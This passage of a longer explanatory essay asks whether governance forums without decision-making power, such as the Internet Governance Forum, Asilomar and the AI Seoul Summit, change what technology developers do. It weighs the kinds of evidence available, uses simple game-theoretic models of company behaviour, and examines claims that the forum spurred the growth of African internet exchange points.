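# Do governance forums without decision-making power change what technology developers do?

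## What are these forums, and what would count as changing what developers do?

A forum without decision-making power brings people together to discuss a subject. It may publish statements or record promises, but it cannot issue rules or penalties. Technology policy has many such forums. Governments, companies, engineers and campaigners meet every year at the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum. Biologists have held conferences on the hazards of their own experiments. Since 2023 governments have run a series of AI summits, where companies that build frontier AI (the most capable current general-purpose models) have signed safety promises.

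People disagree about whether these forums change developer practice, meaning what a company or laboratory actually does when it builds, tests, secures, releases or withholds a technology. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because people count different things as change, such as a speech, a published policy or a delayed product. Checking whether companies kept their promises is a poor test, though it is the most natural one.

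### Three kinds of forum

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) discusses internet policy but cannot make rules. The World Summit on the Information Society, a UN conference that ended in Tunis in 2005, asked the UN Secretary-General to convene the forum to discuss policy, exchange information, advise and, where appropriate, recommend. The summit's text gives the forum no "oversight function" and no part in the day-to-day running of the internet. In *Net Effects*, Caeiro, Zsiboracs and colleagues (2024) counted 9,279 participants from 178 countries at the 2023 meeting in Kyoto.

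At a meeting of researchers, most of the people talking also do the work being discussed. In February 1975 biologists met at Asilomar, in California, to decide whether to end a pause on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* matched kinds of experiment to four levels of containment and listed some that nobody should do yet, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. It had no means of enforcement other than to "urge individual scientists" to use it as a guide until national codes of practice existed.

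Summits can also get companies to sign commitments. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to a set of safety commitments, and the list later grew to 20. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, which is a policy on how it will test for severe risks from its models and what it will do if it finds them. Each also made a pause commitment, a promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company cannot keep its risks below a stated threshold. These public commitments are voluntary, meaning that no law or contract enforces them.

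A regulator, by contrast, can fine a company or take its product off the market. A treaty body works through states, which consent to obligations and then impose them on companies at home. Imperiale and Casadevall point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (2025) that individual scientists organised Asilomar, whereas states made the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force a month later. Standards organisations are more similar to these forums. The Internet Engineering Task Force, for example, writes technical specifications that nobody has to follow, but a product that doesn't follow them may not work with anyone else's. This gives developers a practical reason to follow the specifications that they don't have with a conference report.

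### Five places to look for influence

A forum's influence on a developer could show in any of these places, from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

1. **What the company says.** An executive endorses a principle or praises the forum.
2. **What it publishes.** The company puts out a safety framework or a report on its tests.
3. **Which procedures it runs.** Staff test models for dangerous abilities before release, or restrict who can copy the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
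4. **Which costly decisions it changes.** The company delays a launch, withholds a model or drops a line of research.
5. **Whether harm falls.** Fewer accidents, attacks or injuries follow.

A developer can endorse safety measures at a forum without publishing what it promised there. In the UK government's press release for the Seoul commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai called robust safety measures imperative. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported in November 2025 that none of the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu among them, had published the promised framework.

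Most of the evidence on AI companies concerns what they say and publish, which is easy to miss because the documents describe procedures. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, one of which concerns programmes for detecting insider threats. Only Anthropic's public documents indicated such a programme. The indicator measured disclosure, so a company with an excellent programme that it kept secret would have scored zero, and security is one of the better reasons for secrecy.

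Studies of how frameworks change over time have the same limit. *Silent Revision* (2026) measures undisclosed changes that developers made to their frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that xAI's August 2025 version introduced discretionary language in several places where the February version had used "would". The new wording is a weaker promise, but comparing texts cannot show whether anyone at xAI then tested models differently.

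Costly decisions, such as giving up revenue by holding back a finished product, are better evidence because they are hard to fake. A company can publish a policy or join a scheme at little cost without changing the underlying work, which is called symbolic adoption.

People ultimately care about harm, but it is also the hardest outcome to attribute. A year without a serious AI accident could reflect careful testing, weak models or luck. Raustiala (2000) writes in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* that complex international problems have so many influences that it is often impossible to separate them. Like many analysts, Raustiala therefore settles for observable, desired changes in behaviour.

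### Keeping a promise, and changing because of it

Follow-through is the degree to which a signatory does what it promised, whatever the reason. Effect is the part of a change in practice that would not have happened without the forum or pledge. Raustiala draws this line for treaties, under the names compliance and effectiveness, and the best illustration is whaling. For most of their history the international whaling treaties set total catch quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch anyway. Compliance was nearly perfect and the effect close to nil. (Even the compliance was partly fiction: evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch data.)

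Quotas like these may be deliberate, but a promise can also be met by accident. The Kyoto Protocol measured emissions cuts against 1990, before the Soviet economy collapsed, so Russia had already made huge reductions, as *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* notes. Something similar happened on a smaller scale with the White House pledges. The companies' best average score, 92.2%, was for watermarking and tracing the origin of AI-generated audio and images, but Wang and colleagues explain that many companies met the indicators only because they made no audio or image models.

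Rules can also change behavior when they are widely broken. Los Angeles has exceeded the US Clean Air Act's limits for decades, yet the number of days on which it exceeded the ozone limit fell from as many as 180 a year in the late 1980s to an estimated 60 or fewer in 1999. Most drivers break speed limits, but when Montana replaced its daytime limit with a duty to drive reasonably, the share of motorists driving above 80 miles an hour rose from 2% to 5%. Raustiala acknowledges that other causes were at work in both cases. Still, a demanding pledge could greatly change what its signatories do, even if most of them break it.

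Follow-through counts as an effect only if the company would have acted differently without the forum or pledge. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, so an analyst has to estimate it. Selection makes this difficult, because the companies that sign tend to be those that already behave in the way the pledge describes or that need cover from criticism.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that a high rate of compliance with treaties may show only that governments promised little. They illustrate this with a story about school orchestras. A school board member who favours cutting music budgets attends concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and in a rival district that has not. She hears few mistakes in either and concludes that rehearsals make no difference. But an orchestra short of rehearsal time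 can play easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler, and governments can likewise choose treaties that require little of them. Downs and colleagues would first ask how far an agreement requires its parties to depart from what they would have done without it.

Frontier AI companies have considerable influence over their own programme. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the Seoul signatories as self-selected and says that the laboratories define safety and judge whether they have met their own standard.

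Selection need not explain the whole effect, though. Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement forbids signatories to restrict their current accounts, and Beth Simmons had estimated that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to do so. von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, asked whether the treaty constrained these countries or merely screened for those already inclined to comply, and estimated a reduction of 13 points. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can do both, and that most of the difference between the two estimates came from modeling choices other than the treatment of selection. When they changed only that treatment, one estimate fell from 16.4 points to 12.9.

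That reply applies only partly to company pledges. Simmons and Hopkins's argument depends on governments making political sacrifices to ratify and staking their reputations on behaving well afterwards. A company that signs at a summit sacrifices much less at the start, so its signature is weaker evidence of intent and probably less of a constraint too.

### A worked comparison

Suppose ten companies sign a pledge to let outside experts test their models before release, and ten similar companies do not.

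| | Followed the practice before | Followed it after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 signatories | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| 10 non-signatories | 3 | 5 | +2 |

The estimated effect of the pledge is zero, even though eight of the ten signatories (80%) now follow the practice. That is two more than before, but the number of non-signatories following the practice also rose by two, from three to five, so the estimate is (8 − 6) − (5 − 3) = 0. The calculation uses the non-signatories to estimate what signatories would have done without the pledge. Something else, perhaps pressure from customers, seems to have led two non-signatories to adopt the practice, and the calculation assumes it would have led two signatories to do the same.

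Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison. *MSE-Optimal Difference-in-Differences Estimator* (2026) gives its assumptions as parallel trends, no anticipation and no spillover. Any of these can fail here, which would change the answer.

Parallel trends means that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the pledge. But only four signatories had not already adopted the practice, compared with seven non-signatories. If no company abandoned it, two of those four signatories (50%) took it up, compared with two of the seven non-signatories (29%). If the signatories had instead adopted it at the non-signatories' rate, about 1.1 of them would have changed without the pledge, and the pledge would account for nearly one company's change. We can't tell from the four counts in the table which assumption is right.

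No anticipation means that nobody changed early because the pledge was coming. Suppose two of the six early adopters started outside testing to be ready to sign. The proper starting point is then four, and the effect is (8 − 4) − (5 − 3) = 2. Simmons and Hopkins make this point about treaties, where a country that starts complying shortly before joining may be doing so because of the treaty. The same problem arises with Seoul. In its announcement, the UK government asked companies to publish frameworks "where they have not done so already", and OpenAI noted there that it had adopted its own the year before. An outsider cannot tell from the date alone whether OpenAI was preparing for such pledges or had decided independently.

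No spillover means that the pledge does not affect non-signatories, but it may have. If it made outside testing look normal, and nothing else influenced the companies, then the pledge changed what four companies did, two in each group, and the formula still gives zero. *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* (2025) shows that, in general, the comparison recovers the total effect on signatories minus the indirect effect on non-signatories, and cannot identify the size or direction of either. With ten companies in a group, the estimate also moves by ten percentage points if one company changes what it does.

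### What each type of evidence can show

Participants' testimony is the easiest evidence to get. For *Net Effects*, which the British government commissioned, Caeiro and colleagues interviewed 48 people and asked them to rate the IGF's policy impact for their region or group from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.3, but all 48 had extensive experience of the IGF, and people who found it useless had presumably stopped going. Researchers can use interviews like these to learn how an idea got from a meeting into a company or a ministry, and where to look for records, but not to measure the forum's effect.

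Scoring documents makes comparisons between companies fairer because every company faces the same questions. It can establish that a company published something, which is enough when the company promised only to publish. A missing document is ambiguous, as with the insider-threat programmes, and a high score doesn't show whether the commitment changed what the company did. Wang and colleagues found that the first companies to sign the White House pledges averaged 69.0% and the second group 44.6%, and they suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the pledges better. They ask for future disclosures that would clarify whether companies acted differently than they would have without the commitment.

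Case tracing follows one decision through dated records. For Asilomar, a historian would look for a laboratory that had planned one of the deferred experiments, find out when it dropped the plan, and search its letters and minutes for the reason. This is the best way to study a decision to give up something valuable, because it can rule out rival explanations one at a time. But researchers tend to pick cases where something changed, so a few convincing cases give little idea of how often forums fail.

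Only a controlled comparison, ideally with random assignment, can estimate an average effect across many companies. Without random assignment, researchers can match each signatory with a similar non-signatory. Simmons and Hopkins did this for the monetary treaty, and their estimates were close to Simmons's original ones. Matching accounts only for measurable differences, and it requires comparable companies that did not sign. Such companies were scarce at Seoul from the start. The UK government described the first 16 signatories as the most significant AI companies in the world.

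## How could a forum without power change a company's behaviour?

A forum cannot order a company to change its behaviour, so it can only influence the company's own decisions. Economists and sociologists have described several ways this could happen, and several reasons it might not. A small game helps show some of the differences between them.

### Two companies deciding whether to test

Suppose two AI companies each decide whether to test a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. If both test, each gets a payoff of 3. If both skip, each gets 1, because an accident at either company would hurt both. A company that tests while its rival skips gets 0, since it pays for the tests, loses customers to the rival and still faces the risk. The payoff for skipping while the rival tests depends on how much a head start is worth.

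| The company's choice | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 3 | 0 |
| Skip, if a head start is valuable | 4 | 1 |
| Skip, if a head start is worth little | 2 | 1 |

If a company gets 4 by skipping testing while the other tests, the two are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each does better by skipping, whatever the other does, so both skip and get 1 each instead of the 3 they would get if both tested. Even if they met and sincerely agreed that testing is wise, each would still gain by skipping it. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark built from game-theoretic dilemmas, includes a similar scenario in which two safety leads negotiate an informal standard against misuse. Whichever company quietly loosens its safeguards wins the borderline customers while still benefiting from the other's strictness.

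A pledge helps here only if breaking it brings a penalty, *p*. A company that skips testing then gets 4 − *p* if its rival tests and 1 − *p* if its rival skips, compared with 3 and 0 if it tests. Any penalty above 1 therefore makes testing the better choice whatever the rival does. If breaches can go undetected, the expected penalty has to exceed 1, so if outsiders would catch only one breach in four, the penalty for getting caught has to be more than 4.

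If skipping alone yields only 2, the game is a Stag Hunt, in which each company wants to do what the other does. If the rival tests with probability *q*, testing yields 3*q* on average and skipping yields 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so testing is at least as good once *q* reaches 50%. A company that thinks there is a 40% chance its rival will test will skip (1.4 against 1.2). If a meeting raises that estimate to 60%, the company will test without being threatened (1.8 against 1.6).

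Talk can fail even then, because a company that plans to skip testing still gets 2 instead of 1 if its rival tests. It therefore has a reason to promise to test, whatever it intends, and a sceptical rival would want to see some test results.

### Coordination among rivals

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI companies that can each race, slow down or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading company gets ahead of safety research, both companies face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh take from Thomas Schelling (1960) the idea that rivals may restrain themselves when they share an interest in avoiding a bad outcome, and they work out when that shared interest is enough to produce restraint.

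Whether the firms keep racing depends on the effective hazard, a single measure of how dangerous racing is. Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), only racing is stable. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing (keeping level with safety research) is stable and perpetual racing is not. Between these cutoffs, both are stable. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In an example with a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off pacing, but a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it keeps racing too. This 1.5% difference is enough to keep both firms racing.

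A forum has the most to offer in the middle range, because a better outcome is available there and neither firm can reach it alone. The model doesn't include communication between the firms, however, so it can't show that a meeting would get them there. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its internal models for a time can build up a lead before the other reacts. Over much of the middle range, pacing then lasts only if firms can hide their models just briefly. So a forum that got companies to reveal what they had built might do more than one that collected promises.

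Companies may also have no shared interest in developing safely. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always develop safely can each expect to score 59 in total, and two who never do can each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Both players are better off developing safely only if the risk of disaster is above about 13%. Executives who think the risk is lower would see an agreement to be safe as a loss for everyone, so a forum would first have to change their minds about the risk.

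If companies keep testing because they expect their rivals to, a company that learns its main rival has stopped should be tempted to stop too. Companies that keep testing anyway must have some other reason. If companies skip tests even when they are confident that their rivals are testing, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and reassuring them about their rivals won't help.

### Promises that cost something to break

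A promise can bind a company through its reputation only if it is specific enough to break, which a promise to test "appropriately" is not. Someone must also notice the breach, and the news must reach customers, recruits, investors or officials who care enough to withhold something from the company.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models pledges in a race where unsafe development is faster. Two developers can agree to be safe, and either the partner or an outside institution can punish a breach by slowing the offender down. Some developers in the model promise safety and then act unsafely. Pledges with sanctions led to socially beneficial outcomes in every short race studied. They also avoided a drawback of punishing all risk-taking, which is that it discourages risks worth taking. For example, if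 unsafe development is one and a half times as fast, the model's formulas make it the better choice for everyone when the chance of disaster is below 33%. Individual and collective interests conflict between 33% and 78%.

A forum has no such sanction, so the press, customers or staff would have to supply one. It also matters that the agreement is conditional. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, with a penalty above 1, suppose each company can choose whether to sign. If a signature binds a company whatever its rival does, the company gets 4 instead of 3 by staying out when its rival signs, and 1 instead of 0 by staying out when its rival doesn't, so neither signs. If the pledge takes effect only when both have signed, signing can't hurt, and both can get 3. This may help explain why some AI companies' safety frameworks make commitments depend on what competitors do. By the same reasoning, a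 company that signs an unconditional pledge probably expects only a small penalty for breaking it, or has other reasons to keep it.

The reputational account would be hard to defend if companies openly broke clear promises without losing business, staff or political goodwill. The same would be true if signatories were no more likely to keep promises that outsiders can check than promises that outsiders can't.

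### The threat of a law

Companies may also act voluntarily to avoid a law that would cost them more. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, analysed a polluter bargaining with a regulator when legislation is possible. If a law would cost the company 10 and has a 30% chance of passing, the company should accept any voluntary deal that costs it less than 3 and removes the threat. In their model with one company, a deal that benefits both sides always exists, and the company generally agrees to cut more pollution when a law is more likely. On this account, a forum is mostly a place for the company and the regulator to negotiate the deal.

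With several companies, each may hope that the others will do enough to prevent the law. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, studied this free-riding problem when a threat applies to a whole industry. With two companies, the result depends on what triggers the law. Suppose a company that skips testing alone gets a payoff of 4, and the threatened law lowers each company's expected payoff by 2. If lawmakers act only when both companies skip, each prefers to test only if the other doesn't, so one tests and the other free-rides. If lawmakers act when either company skips, a company gets 2 if it skips alone, −1 if both skip and −2 if it tests alone. It should then test if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to test. This threat turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, in which talk can help.

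Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, replaced Segerson and Miceli's regulator with citizens. Organising a political campaign is expensive, so an industry can clean up just enough that its critics no longer find a campaign worthwhile. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat and found that companies cut toxic releases as membership rose. Membership is an imperfect measure, since places with more conservationists probably also have greener customers and employees.

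Lyon and Maxwell, two of the same economists, raised the main objection in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000). They pointed out that American officials often created voluntary programmes because a law had no chance of passing. The Clinton administration proposed an energy tax in 1993, withdrew it when it faced defeat in the Senate, and later that year launched a climate plan that relied heavily on voluntary programmes. None of the environmental officials Lyon and Maxwell interviewed mentioned regulatory threats as important in creating these programmes. In their model, companies act on their own initiative only to prevent a tax. Companies do more as the threat grows, until preventing the tax costs too much, and then their effort drops sharply.

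If companies change their behaviour because they fear legislation, we would expect them to relax when a bill fails. This explanation is wrong if they keep up expensive practices for years afterwards, or adopt them when nobody is proposing a law.

Some companies might welcome a law. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general-purpose AI model and another that adapts it. Regulation can make the product safer and leave both companies better off, because it guarantees that each will do its share of the safety work. But a weak minimum standard can lead the company that builds the model to invest less in safety, leaving the product less safe than it would be with no rule. A weak pledge could conceivably have the same effect.

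### Shared knowledge and new institutions

A forum may change a company's behaviour by giving it useful information. Lyon and Maxwell describe why the American manufacturer Johnson & Johnson joined several of the government's voluntary energy programmes. One offered case studies of what other companies had saved by replacing their lights, and another offered a database of motors and their vendors. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that AI companies coordinate on safety research, partly to avoid a race to the bottom. In the two-company game, if shared methods made testing cheaper by more than 1, each company would test even in the Prisoner's Dilemma with no penalty.

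A forum can also change behaviour less directly, by giving developers a shared vocabulary. Asilomar's four levels of containment let biologists describe an experiment's precautions in terms that other laboratories could understand and compare. Without agreed terms, nobody can tell which company takes weaker precautions, so companies face little pressure to protect their reputations and find it hard to coordinate.

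Information from the forum is a poor explanation for why companies started running a test if they already knew how to run it. It is also a poor explanation if companies with no access to the forum's discussions or documents started at the same time as everyone else.

A meeting can also lead people to found an organisation that outlasts it. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that once a society accepts certain rules about how to do a kind of work, new organisations form around those rules and existing ones add departments to match. For example, after psychologists developed a theory of personnel selection and certified specialists in it, personnel departments appeared in all sorts of organisations. A forum might start this process by defining a job, such as testing AI models for severe risks. A body to do that job would then need funding, skilled staff and access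 to the models, so any effect on companies would come late. The meeting can't be credited with the new body if the founders already had a budget and a plan, and the body has had little effect if companies ignore its findings.

### Joining without changing

Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt the expected departments and policies because doing so wins legitimacy and resources, whether or not it improves the work. The policies then get in the way of the work. An organisation can resolve this conflict by decoupling the two, which means publicly keeping the policy while staff do whatever is practical. It also keeps inspection to a minimum, because inspection would expose the gap. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates.

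They expected this where outsiders struggle to judge the output, and their examples included research and development units. Safety testing of frontier models probably qualifies, since few outsiders can tell a thorough evaluation from a superficial one. Organisations in the same industry would then have similar policies but very different practices.

Companies can decouple their policies from their practice without being cynical. Meyer and Rowan thought that people who publicly commit themselves to a policy often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. A safety framework first adopted for appearances could therefore give sincere employees something to appeal to. The view that such frameworks are only symbolic would be wrong about a company that opened its testing to hostile inspectors, or whose staff used the framework to stop a profitable launch.

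Joining for cover is more deliberate. A company under criticism signs because membership deflects some of it, and this benefits the company whenever the goodwill is worth more than the expected penalty for breaking the promise. But companies that join for credit may already be improving. After a 1986 law made American companies report their toxic emissions, Dow, DuPont and Monsanto began cutting theirs, and by Lyon and Maxwell's account they then asked the Environmental Protection Agency for formal recognition. By most accounts the agency's 33/50 programme grew out of such requests. Comparing members' emissions before and after the reporting law would therefore overstate the programme's effect, because it would include cuts that had already begun. The suspicion that companies join for cover is wrong if the most heavily criticised ones stay out, or if members improve faster than similar non-members.

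### Pledges that weaken the pressure for law

A pledge could also make things worse by persuading people that they no longer need a law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested this in experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, especially when every company in the industry had joined.

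Later experiments on the public found much less. In *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023) told some of more than 2,800 American participants about real company programmes. Reading about Coca-Cola's plastic waste pledges had no significant effect on support for a bottle deposit law. Reading about Walmart's efforts on insecticides that harm bees raised support for regulation by about 3 points out of 100. Participants who read about Walmart thought the company less likely to oppose regulation, a belief associated with more support for it. They also thought the problem was already being fixed, which was associated with less support. When Kim and colleagues repeated the 2018 test of a whole industry acting together, they found no effect in the full sample and a fall in support of under two points among participants who passed a check on the information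 they had been given. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, also found that announced corporate changes can increase support for legislation, depending on people's politics.

Pledges therefore probably do little to change the public's mind about regulation. However, Kim and colleagues did not repeat the experiments on officials and activists, and they say their results provide little evidence about whether voluntary efforts make companies more credible when they lobby regulators directly. For a technical subject like frontier AI, pledges seem more likely to influence regulation through direct lobbying than through public opinion.

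Voluntary action by companies can benefit society even when it prevents a law. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* concludes from a model that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, society is better off when industry action prevents a tax, because the regulator drops the tax only if the companies have done enough. But their regulator can see exactly what the companies have done. That safeguard is lost when companies decouple their pledges from their practices, and a symbolic pledge that stalls a law then leaves society with neither the law nor a change in behaviour.

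### What each account predicts

| Account | Whose practice changes | When |
|---|---|---|
| Shared information | Any company that gets the material, whether or not it signs | Soon after the material appears |
| Costly promises | Signatories, mainly where outsiders can check | While someone is watching |
| Coordination | Rivals, together | Once each can see what the others do, and until one drops out |
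| Threat of law | Companies the law would cover | As a bill gains support, fading if it dies |
| New institutions | Companies that give the new body access | Late, once it has staff and expertise |
| Symbolic adoption | Almost nobody's, though policies become more alike | Policies appear by the deadline |
| Joining for cover | Nobody's, beyond changes already under way | Signing follows criticism |
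| Weaker pressure for law | Companies do just enough to stall a bill | Before lawmakers decide, with less interest in a law afterwards |

Many of these accounts predict that companies will sign, publish policies and perhaps hire some staff in the first few months. They differ on what companies will do later, when a bill fails, a rival stops testing or reporters lose interest.

The cost of a change also helps to show which explanation applies. Information can explain why a company adopts a cheap test, but rarely why it gives up revenue. If a company delayed a profitable launch when no legislation was pending and a rival was about to release its own product, the most likely explanations would be that it had made a promise that would be too damaging to break, or that it believed the launch was dangerous.

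## Did the Internet Governance Forum change what internet companies and network operators do?

In 2005 many governments objected to American oversight of the domain name system, which turns names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. ICANN, an American non-profit, coordinates the system. CircleID, an internet industry site, reported that the Tunis summit left the United States and ICANN in control for the time being, and that the argument would continue in a new United Nations forum, the Internet Governance Forum.

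The World Summit on the Information Society gave the Internet Governance Forum twelve tasks in paragraph 72 of its closing document, the Tunis Agenda. Nearly all consist of talking, though one is to help find solutions to misuse of the internet. Under paragraph 77, the forum has no power of oversight and does not replace any existing institution. Its survival was also uncertain, because governments asked the UN Secretary-General to review within five years whether it should continue.

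### How the forum works

Governments have hosted nineteen of the forum's twenty annual meetings (Internet Governance Forum, 2025). The other took place online during the pandemic. Participants propose the sessions, and an advisory group with members from governments, companies, civil society and the technical community steers the programme. The 2025 meeting in Lillestrøm, Norway, had more than 9,000 participants and over 260 sessions (IGF Secretariat, *IGF 2025 Progress Report*, 2026). The main written result is a collection of "messages" drawn from the session reports. The next meeting will run from 14 to 18 December 2026, online and in Nairobi (Association for Progressive Communications, *APC at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) 2026*, 2026).

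Between meetings, groups called dynamic coalitions write manuals and guidelines on particular subjects, and people in many countries have set up national and regional forums modelled on the global one. Caeiro and colleagues counted 162 of these forums in 2023, including youth forums. To be officially recognised, a forum must be open and non-commercial, and its organisers must include at least three kinds of participant, such as government, business and civil society. National forums may matter more to network operators than the global meeting does, because rival operators can use them to discuss a problem in their own country with each other and with the regulator that licenses them.

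On 17 December 2025 the UN made the forum permanent. Delegates adopted the decision by consensus, though Afnic, the French domain registry, reports that they disputed its text until the last few days. In its *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), the UN General Assembly promised the forum a continuing secretariat, asked for a proposal on sustainable funding, and told UN bodies to take the forum's results into account. The paragraphs on the forum place no such duty on companies. They do call for "more substantive outcomes that can achieve greater impact", so even the governments that made the forum permanent seem to have wanted more from it.

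### Two reports written for the review

Much of the evidence for the forum's influence comes from two reports published as this decision approached. The British government commissioned the first, *Net Effects*, from Caeiro and colleagues. Its publisher, the DNS Research Federation (2024), expected it to inform the negotiations.

Besides interviewing participants, Caeiro and colleagues used software to analyse about 1,500 documents, mostly session proposals and transcripts. They called an impact direct if they found strong evidence that the forum had influenced an outcome, and indirect if the forum had contributed but wider developments had probably shaped the outcome too. The distinction is sensible, but they had no comparison group, so they sorted the cases by judgement, using the interviews and documents. The software analysis can show when a subject became popular at the forum, but not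 whether anyone acted on it afterwards.

The interviewees were also unusually committed to the forum. Caeiro and colleagues gave priority to people with leadership roles in the forum or in the internet industry, and held 29 of the 44 interviews at the forum's 2023 meeting in Kyoto. 93% of interviewees rated their support for renewing the forum's mandate at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers also set out to document positive impact, so they had little reason to look for cases where years of discussion led to nothing. They did report that many of the experts warned them that concrete impact would be hard to demonstrate.

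The second report, *Footprints of 20 Years of the Internet Governance Forum* (2025), came from ICANN and the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes internet access and open standards. Both organisations had a stake in the review. The Internet Society's *Launch of New Report on IGF Impact* (2025) presents the UN's choice as one between keeping the existing open model and moving towards centralised control by governments. ICANN in particular could lose authority if governments took over. Several of the successes in *Footprints* are the two organisations' own projects.

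For each case, ICANN and the Internet Society describe a problem, list the forum's sessions on it and describe what happened afterwards. They concede that the forum's impact is "difficult to trace", because people carry out the solutions elsewhere. The Internet Society was less cautious than ICANN in publicizing the report. In its press release, *What Held the Internet Together for 20 Years* (2025), it promised "clear evidence" of how cooperation had kept the internet together. In *What Holds the Internet Together and Why It's Now at Risk* (2025), ICANN used nearly the same sentence but wrote that the report "illustrates" this.

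### Internet exchange points in Africa

An internet exchange point is a place where networks pass traffic directly to each other. Without one, a message between two customers in the same city may travel through another continent, and both networks pay to carry it. ICANN and the Internet Society report that Kenya's exchange cut the delay on local traffic from 200–600 milliseconds to 2–10 milliseconds and saved local providers nearly $1.5 million a year.

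The growth of internet exchange points in Africa is the strongest case for the forum's influence, and *Net Effects* lists it as a direct impact. Africa had about 12 working exchanges in 2007 and 53 in 2023, in 36 countries.

The forum could plausibly have helped exchanges get started. An exchange can be cheap to set up (one estimate at a Pacific regional forum in 2017 was $1,000), and the main obstacles are mistrust between competitors, a shortage of skills and unclear rules about whether an exchange needs a licence. An exchange is also worth little to the first network that connects but a lot once its rivals have joined, which makes it a Stag Hunt, where talk can work without penalties. Caeiro and colleagues describe a sequence consistent with this, in which speakers at the global meetings explained why exchanges matter, regional forums turned to funding from 2012, and national forums gave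 operators and regulators a neutral place to settle the practical details.

The growth from 12 to 53 exchanges is less impressive than it looks. The figure of 12 is one interviewee's recollection of how many "functioning, responsive" exchanges there were. The increase is also 4.4-fold, not fivefold as Caeiro and colleagues say in one passage, and their figures for the years between show no obvious turning point.

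| Period | Exchanges at start | Exchanges at end | Added per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2010 | 12 | 19 | 2.3 |
| 2010–2020 | 19 | 46 | 2.7 |
| 2020–2023 | 46 | 53 | 2.3 |

A steady rise is consistent with the claim, because the forum was meeting throughout. But it shows no sign of growth speeding up after regional forums took up funding in 2012, and neither report includes the trend from before the forum existed.

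Other organisations were also supporting exchanges. The African Union ran the African Internet Exchange System with money from Luxembourg and from an infrastructure fund set up by the European Union and African countries. The Internet Society had its own programme of training and technical help. Caeiro and colleagues attribute the donors' money partly to the forum, because organisers met and reported their successes there. They also say that one regional organiser used the forum's meetings to apply for and win a grant. However, before the forum first met, the governments that created it had already called for national and regional exchanges in paragraph 50 of the Tunis Agenda, and had recommended that donors consider funding them. Donors might well have acted on that recommendation without the forum.

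Kenya is weak evidence for a different reason. Its exchange was running by 2002, four years before the forum's first meeting, so the savings there show that exchanges are useful, but not that the forum produced them. Claims about the forum's influence have also grown stronger as they were repeated. ICANN and the Internet Society wrote that the forum's discussions had contributed to the spread of exchanges. InternetNZ's summary of their report, *Footprints of 20 Years of the Internet Governance Forum*, says the growth "came from sharing ideas at IGF sessions" and gives Kenya and Nigeria as examples.

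A more specific claim, made at a session of the 2018 global meeting, is that discussions at Bosnia's national forum led to the creation of an internet exchange there. A researcher could check this by finding out when the operators first agreed to connect, who proposed it, and whether they were already negotiating before the forum discussions.

Researchers could also test the general claim, because national forums started in different years and exchanges have opening dates. They could check whether countries opened exchanges sooner after their forums began than similar countries without forums did. Neither report includes this test. Faster openings would not by themselves show that the forums were responsible, because a country with an energetic group of network engineers is likely to get both a forum and an exchange.

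The forum probably helped some exchanges open sooner, particularly where competitors needed a neutral place to meet. Neither report contains good evidence that the forum was responsible for most of the 41 exchanges Africa added.

### Licences for community networks

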